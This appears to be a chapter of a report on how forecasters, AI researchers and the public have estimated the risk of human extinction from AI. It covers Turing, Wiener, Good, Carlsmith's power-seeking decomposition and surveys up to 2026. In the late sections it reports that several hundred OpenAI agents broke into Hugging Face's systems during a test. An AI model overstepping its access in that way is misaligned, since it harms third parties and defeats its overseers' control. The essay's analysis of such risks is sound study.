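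| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Average of a survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

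The easiest methods of estimating existential risk have the worst ratings, which helps explain why there are so many poor estimates. Beard and colleagues also blame authors' concern for their reputations, since admitting uncertainty makes them look less credible and setting out their reasoning makes any mistakes easier to find. They wanted researchers to use structured elicitation much more.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

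The largest exercise of that kind ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which includes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general.

The participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and next in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and they wrote down their reasons.

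The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would be settled within a few years, and they gave prizes for explanations that helped other people. For distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends the method for questions that nobody can check against events. However, it may reward forecasters for knowing what others think rather than for understanding the world. People who scored well on it gave lower estimates of every risk. The superforecasters beat the experts, but only because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them had been discussing forecasts together for years.

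These are the median answers for the period to 2100. For each separate cause, the experts are the specialists in that cause.

| Cause | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 6% | 1% | 20% | 9% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 8% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | not asked | not asked |

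The organisers left out catastrophes from engineered pathogens because their funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas. In a survey afterwards, the median superforecaster put that risk at 0.8%.

The gap between the two groups' estimates was largest for AI in percentage points, but the largest ratio was for extinction from engineered pathogens, where the experts' estimate was a hundred times higher.

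Much of the gap between the estimates for catastrophe and extinction comes from defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Several teams argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely hard. About two million people live in the Sahara, and around ten thousand belong to tribes with no outside contact, so even a terrible plague or war might leave at least 5,000 of them alive. Astral Codex Ten suggests that participants rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction because it could hunt down survivors.

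Members of the same group also disagreed enormously. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty.

### Why so few minds changed

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that participants were still at a stalemate after four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their existing views when there is little risk of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

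Some participants simply blamed the poor quality of the debate. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions, and he could not get sceptics to look closely at why he thought AI was more than hype. Others remembered slow comment threads and careless answers, including higher probabilities for 2030 than for 2050.

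The institute tested this explanation by bringing together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, reports that the worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but their views hardly converged. They expected even the most informative question they could find that would be answered by 2030 to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

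Both groups agreed that AI was about 90% likely to outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction or at least halve the population and greatly reduce wellbeing. So they disagreed partly about when the danger would come. However, the sceptics' estimate covered a long period and a much broader outcome than extinction.

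In the original tournament, people who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from pandemics and nuclear war as high. Karger thinks the two sides may have different general views of how fragile the world is and how well governments respond to danger. That would explain why arguments about AI in particular had so little effect.

### Who answered

About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has made existential risk one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already think extinction is a serious possibility are more likely to study it and to spend months discussing it. A reader commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take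 strange ideas seriously.

This probably made the expert medians higher than a random sample of specialists would have given. It is hard to say by how much, because nobody has a list of all the experts on human extinction to sample from. The problem also affected skilled forecasters. In summer 2022, users of Metaculus, a forecasting website popular with people who worry about existential risk, put the chance of a very similar catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, more than three times the superforecasters' 9%.

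### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed educated members of the public and found that their answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When others saw examples of very unlikely events and then gave the chance as "1 in" some number, the median was below 1 in 10 million, lower by a factor of about a million.

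Someone who wants to say "very unlikely, but not impossible" might write 1% or 5% on a percentage scale, because everyday percentages run from 1 to 99. But 5% is 1 in 20, which looks enormous next to the odds of being struck by lightning. The researchers changed the format and the examples together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Earlier surveys of the public had a similar problem. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 study by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley in which the lowest available answer was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so respondents could not give an estimate as low as one in a million. An answer of 2 in 10 was labelled a "Slight possibility".

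Nobody knows how much this affects specialists. One of the institute's employees thought that experts, who mostly had settled views, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, would be less easily swayed. That is plausible, but the effect on them could still be large. Even if asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor only one-thousandth as large as the public's, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000.

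The participants had also seen seven earlier estimates in the background material on AI, four of them exactly 5%. The AI experts' median of 3% is close to that. The experts may have had good reasons to agree with those estimates, but the tournament cannot show whether their median would have been 3% if they hadn't seen them.

Even a careful interviewer can influence experts' answers. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists whether a natural disease could kill a billion people. Most said it could not. Manheim then pressed them for a fundamental reason why not and asked what such a disease would have to be like, after which only one still called it impossible. The specialists had probably dismissed the idea at first without thinking about it, but Manheim had also argued one side before asking for a number.

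### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. This is the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
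|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and this time the experts did worse. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking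 the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose extinction forecasts to trust, but the correlations between the two were all close to zero. There were only 38 questions, and most had little to do with extinction. The institute will be able to check another batch in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have declared by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

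The superforecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, but correcting that mistake would not bring their estimates of extinction from AI close to the experts'. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. When the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most did not want to change their forecasts.

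Waiting until 2100 would not help much either. Suppose someone today thinks the risk of extinction from AI by then is equally likely to be 3% or 0.38%. If humanity survives, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the 3% estimate only from 50% to 49.3%. Forecasters of extinction cannot learn from frequent mistakes, as weather forecasters do.

### Whether to publish such numbers

Karger concedes that researchers do not know how to elicit very small probabilities, and that the tournament's figures may be too high or too low. He defends publishing them because politicians and officials already rely on forecasts they never state. A legislator who holds a hearing on AI and pandemics is assuming that the risk is big enough to matter. Once a figure is published, critics can say whether they think it is too high or too low, and researchers can follow how opinion changes. He compares this with the surveys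 of professional forecasters that central banks have used since the 1960s to track inflation expectations.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because economists later find out what inflation was and can correct themselves. Karger's argument also leaves out a drawback of publishing estimates, which is that a number with no visible reasoning is easy to repeat. Beard and colleagues complain that researchers keep repeating badly made estimates when better ones are available. The tournament avoided the worst of this by publishing hundreds of pages of arguments along with the medians, so a reader who thinks the superforecasters misunderstood AI can at least check their reasoning.

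The size of the estimates also matters more for some decisions than for others. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, although their median estimates of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. A donor could therefore have taken the same advice from either group, but a government deciding whether to delay AI, at a cost of many billions, could not have done so.

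## How AI researchers have judged the risk from AI, 1951 to 2026

AI is the largest risk in Ord's total and in the extinction forecasts of the 2022 tournament, but many of the people who made those estimates had never built an AI system. AI researchers have argued about the danger since the first computers ran, but nobody asked a large number of them for a probability until 2016.

### Early warnings and replies

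In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose theoretical work underlies the modern computer, told a discussion group in Manchester that machines able to think would soon outstrip people. He said, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." In a BBC talk that year, he imagined people controlling such machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it remote but "not astronomically remote".

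Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who studied feedback and control, explained in *Science* in May 1960 how a machine could do harm without malice. A machine pursues exactly the goal it is given, and it may work so fast that its operators notice a mistake too late to stop it. Wiener compared this to a horror story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

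One of Wiener's examples was a program that had learned to play draughts better than its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that only what people put into it comes out. He argued that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote.

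Samuel was right about the programs of 1960, but Wiener's argument did not require a machine to have a will. Most of the later worry has been about the "subsidiary" intentions. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on and has more money or computing power, so it may seek these things even though no programmer asked it to. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

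In 1965 I. J. Good, a stationician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought somebody would probably build one before 2000, and his paper began by claiming that human survival depended on building one soon. In notes from 1998, quoted by the writer James Barrat, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

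### Why the question faded and came back

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government how little the field had delivered, and Britain cut its funding. A second slump followed in the late 1980s. By then, researchers who talked about superhuman machines sounded like the people whose failed promises had embarrassed the field. Researchers had good reason to think the risk from such machines was distant, but they had not solved the problem.

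In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a site chosen because biologists had met there in 1975. The panel was generally sceptical that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control, and suggested that scientists explain to the public why they were not worried. It also called for more research on how to check what complex systems would do. Unlike the biologists, who had met while a moratorium was in force, the AI researchers had no work to halt, since none of them thought they were close to building a dangerous machine. The panel published no probabilities that could be tested later.

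The dispute became public in 2014. That year Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, later replied that a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without working out what they would breathe. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, said in 2015 that he did not expect AI to match human ability before 2070.

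Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had already surveyed experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people replied. The median respondent saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. On average, respondents gave human-level AI an 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a figure that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) still uses. The average was 24% among people who attended conferences on AGI, but 8% among the 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors.

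### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the only long series of surveys sent to everyone who published at leading AI conferences. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has asked two main questions about extreme outcomes.

For one question, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist one day, and divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. For the other question, added in 2022, they estimate how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or something comparable, without assuming that such machines will exist.

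| Fielded | Respondents | Response rate | Outcome, as worded | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% | 16.2% | 41–51%, depending on wording |
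| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | as in 2023 | 10% | 18.3% | 51%, all wordings together |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 results. Respondents were hopeful on the whole, with median probabilities of 25% for a good outcome and 20% for an extremely good one. They gave only a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them, so most did not expect I. J. Good's intelligence explosion.

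A separate team asked a similar question in 2019 and got a lower answer, so the worry did not grow steadily. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a median probability of 2% for an outcome as bad as extinction. One in nine respondents assigned zero probability to both bad and neutral outcomes.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the 2023 survey, for which AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two publication venues to six. The December 2024 results were not published until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces the quartiles, which show that the lowest quarter put it at 1% or less. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which fairly describes the numbers.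 Even without the highest and lowest quarters, the answers differ by up to a factor of 25, so a reader who wants to defer to the experts still has to choose among them.

The median estimate doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this exaggerates the change. People answer in round numbers, and few pick anything between 5% and 10%, so the median usually jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents answering 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%. The mean rose by only two percentage points. In 2022, 48% of respondents had already answered at least 10% to a slightly different question.

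### Who answered and what they were asked

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 did not reply. Of those who did, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone invited had replied, that share could have been anywhere from about 5%, if all the others had put the risk below 10%, to about 95%, if none had. Narrowing this range would require evidence about why people did not reply, which the raw numbers don't provide.

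In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds to common doubts about who answered the survey, mostly with data from 2023. The invitation offered payment and mentioned "the future of AI progress" but no risks. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Women replied at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so underrepresenting them would make the survey's estimates of those risks too low. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates.

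Her best evidence comes from respondents who said that superhuman machines had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This rules out the simplest objection, that the median was 5% because people already worried about AI were more likely to take the survey. Other biases are still possible, because the uninterested people who replied may differ from those who did not.

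The wording of the question matters more. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median answer was 10%, against 5% for the general question. Yet loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than the catastrophe itself. Because the versions were assigned at random, the added words must have raised the answers, perhaps by bringing a specific scenario to mind.

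Forecast dates are even more sensitive to how the question is worded. In 2024 the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, and of machines being able to take over every occupation by 2098. Those dates are 56 years apart, though the two milestones sound nearly the same.

Grace also considers whether people who wrote 5% meant something tiny, as members of the public apparently did when the Forecasting Research Institute compared answers given as percentages with answers given as odds. She argues that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and that the theory cannot explain the many answers of 10%, 25% or 50%. This is persuasive for the upper half of the sample, but those who wrote 1% may still have meant much less.

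She concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability concerns actual extinction. The question also covers permanent disempowerment, and several respondents named outcomes of that kind in their comments. Campaigners often leave disempowerment out. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues against building superhuman AI, described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). His description leaves out any respondent who expected people to survive under the permanent rule of machines, though that answer would also have counted towards the 10%.

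Open questions produce very different results. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people invited to that survey responded. Even with a perfect sample, the 3% would not contradict the 51%, because someone can think extinction is 10% likely in the long run and still worry more about fraud next year. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which scenarios for the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, 83% chose the spread of false information and 46% chose a powerful AI with badly set goals.

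The definition of harm can change the estimate even more. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a three-round Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 risks, including inequality and unemployment. But the study counted either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, and a financial loss of that size is far from extinction.

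### What divides the experts

In a 2021 report the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. By 2070:

- people can build AI that plans and acts strategically (65%)
- they have strong incentives to do so (80%)
- systems that do not seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that do (40%)
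- some systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage (65%)
- this grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%)
- the result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Someone who accepted every figure except the third and fifth would get about 20% by putting those two at 80%, or 0.3% by putting them at 10%. Reasonable people who disagree about only two steps can therefore reach estimates more than sixty times apart. Like any fault tree, the list can also miss routes to disaster, such as a person using AI to make a weapon. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%.

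Many academics doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. In 2025 another AAAI panel published its findings along with a survey of 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. About three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. That spring, AFP reported that many researchers regarded the laboratories' talk of imminent superhuman machines as marketing (*Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI*, The Star, 2025).

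Differences in expected timing explain less of the disagreement about risk than one might expect, however. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence moved twelve years earlier, from 2059 to 2047, but the median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%.

A more central question is whether engineers can control such a system, and here the two sides still resemble Wiener and Samuel. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects designers to build in limits as systems improve, much as engineers made jet engines reliable. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the comparison with engines fails. As IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading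 AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarises their argument, developers grow neural networks rather than design them, so nobody can inspect the networks' plans, and a system that can rewrite itself may not keep the goals it had in training. LeCun's analogy also assumes that engineers can learn from failures, as they did with engines, which would not be possible if a single failure were final.

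Experts who are more familiar with the arguments for AI risk tend to worry more about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts knew the fewest AI safety concepts. Field concluded that these concepts should be explained better. But lack of concern may also explain the unfamiliarity, since people seldom read up on a danger they find implausible. AI Impacts found a much weaker pattern in a larger sample. People who had thought a lot about superhuman machines gave only somewhat higher risk estimates than those who had not. Still, 78% of Field's experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

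### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the way both camps frame the question. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. After a method is invented, companies have to build products from it, and customers have to reorganise their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings. Safety rules slow adoption further in hospitals, power stations and other places where mistakes can kill people.

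Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the danger from an AI system comes from the power people give it, however clever the system is. They expect that an AI would have to prove itself on smaller tasks before anyone put it in charge of something vital, and that one that pursued its goals too literally would fail those tasks. People who deployed an AI could still limit its access, monitor it and keep the means to shut it off. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than try to stop a superintelligence, a concept they consider too vague to be useful.

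They had criticised estimates of the probability of extinction in a 2024 essay, and they were still arguing against such forecasts in September 2026. They argue that there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so the numbers rest on personal judgement that nobody can check. They conclude that governments should not use such numbers to justify restricting what people may do. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, similarly says in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. She contrasts this with concrete hazards, such as the use of AI in nuclear operations, which she says need rigorous testing.

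Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but replies, like Karger, that any policy, including leaving AI alone, rests on somebody's guess about the future. The surveys also refuted the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, which is a good reason to have run them. This defence is consistent with what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the numbers, because a median of 10% is solid evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, even though it is very weak evidence that the danger is 10%.

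An incident in July 2026 exposed a gap in the argument from slow adoption. During a test, several hundred of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. No customer had given the agents any power, so the caution of hospitals and power stations about adopting AI offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that tighter limits on the agents' access, of the kind they recommend, might have prevented the break-in, and that the damage was far from catastrophic.

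### From the 2023 statement to September 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, also signed, but LeCun did not.

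The organisers kept the text short to make it easier for experts to voice such concerns. Like the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, it gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it. The signatures therefore do not show how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

Insiders had for years called such estimates "P(doom)", meaning a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. L'Express traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. Scribner notes that some people use it to mean extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given 99.99%.

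On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed and gave a numerical estimate of the risk. Other researchers then gave their own estimates, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists some of the higher ones.

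| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | extinction within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction, no date given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | reportedly 70% | extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

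Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave no percentage but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

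These figures are further apart than they look. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year if spread evenly. Williams's 70% over three years is about 33% a year, but his estimate was for a world in which nobody slows down. Survey respondents could assume that governments and companies would respond to the danger. Someone who expected a strong response could report a low risk while thinking AI would be extremely dangerous without one.

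Attributions and time periods also changed as people repeated the estimates. L'Express credits Coxon with the 10% figure, but the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes it from Hubinger. The Los Angeles Times' own summary shortened Hubinger's period from the next ten years to "this decade", which had little more than three years left.

Insiders can see unreleased models and internal test results, so their alarm deserves more weight than an outsider's. But Hubinger and Nanda work on AI safety, which attracts people who already think AI is dangerous, and a few people who volunteered their views cannot represent the thousands who work at these companies. Hinton said of his 10% that nobody knows how to estimate it, and he told CNN in August that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". The International AI Safety Report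 of 2026, from a panel that Bengio chairs, judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. That is compatible with Hubinger's estimate because his concerned systems that companies might build over the following ten years.

### Whether the typical researcher moved

People worried about AI certainly became more prominent. According to a September 2026 Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, they had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. The Hugging Face break-in, several similar incidents and Coxon's resignation then put them back on the front pages within about two months.

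There is much less evidence that ordinary researchers had changed their minds. Those surveyed in December 2024 were slightly more worried than those surveyed in 2023. No survey of that size has reported newer answers, though two smaller ones followed in autumn 2026.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the chance at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group declined to guess. The three professors make up 6% of the sample and work at the same university, so the poll shows the range of Nordic expert opinion but not its median.

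From 1 to 9 October, the technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Even a random sample of 103 people from the whole field would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the result is consistent with no change from the 51% of 2024, despite a month of alarming headlines before the survey. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good and 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad.

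Opinion about what to do may have shifted more than opinion about the odds. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents said a faster global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, and 34% said a slower one. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40% wanted to slow down the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Sampling error alone can't explain the gap, but the questions differed, and people who felt strongly after Coxon's resignation may have been more likely to respond. The November 2026 preprint *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* also found more pessimism. Only 33% of the AI practitioners it covered had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of experts in an earlier Pew Research Center survey, though the two groups were recruited differently.

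The organisers of AI Impacts' survey think it also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, the group that raised the alarm, because it finds people through their publications and those companies now publish less. If the incidents of 2026 changed minds at those companies first, a survey of conference authors would be slow to show it.

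## What the public thinks of the risk from AI, 2015 to 2026

Between late May and mid-October 2026, pollsters variously reported that 27%, 33%, 63% and 73% of Americans thought AI might end humanity or threaten its survival. The pollsters asked different questions, offered different answers and set different thresholds for counting someone as worried. These differences probably explain the wide range better than a swing in opinion in under five months. Measuring whether people have become more afraid requires comparing answers to the same question over time.

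### The same question over time

Most surveys about AI measure opinion at only one point in time, according to the research website Our World in Data. An early exception was a poll by Monmouth University in New Jersey, which asked Americans in 2015 and again in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, whether they worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were at least somewhat worried rose from 44% to 55%.

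A longer series began in April 2023, when the British polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a late-2024 result for the same wording, and YouGov (2025) gives two more.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
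|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Americans were no more worried in mid-2025 than in 2023, although AI had become far more capable. The later samples had about 1,100 people each, so any one figure could be off by about four percentage points. The 2024 dip is too large to be sampling error, but the 2025 recovery is only just large enough to count as a real change.

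Concern about extinction then rose among liberals but not conservatives. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, down from 45%. If about a quarter of adults are liberals, their change alone would add about five points to the national figure, bringing it to roughly 50% if moderates' concern had not changed. YouGov's early 2026 figure of 41% is not part of the same series, because it measured concern that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming the technology.

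Views of AI's more ordinary effects worsened earlier. The share of Americans expecting AI to be bad for society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and YouGov (2026) found it at 46% the following spring. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). But when Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53% said more harm, little changed since March. Between those two polls, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and researchers had begun publicly warning of extinction, but these events apparently did little to change what people expected from AI day to day.

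### How likely people think extinction is

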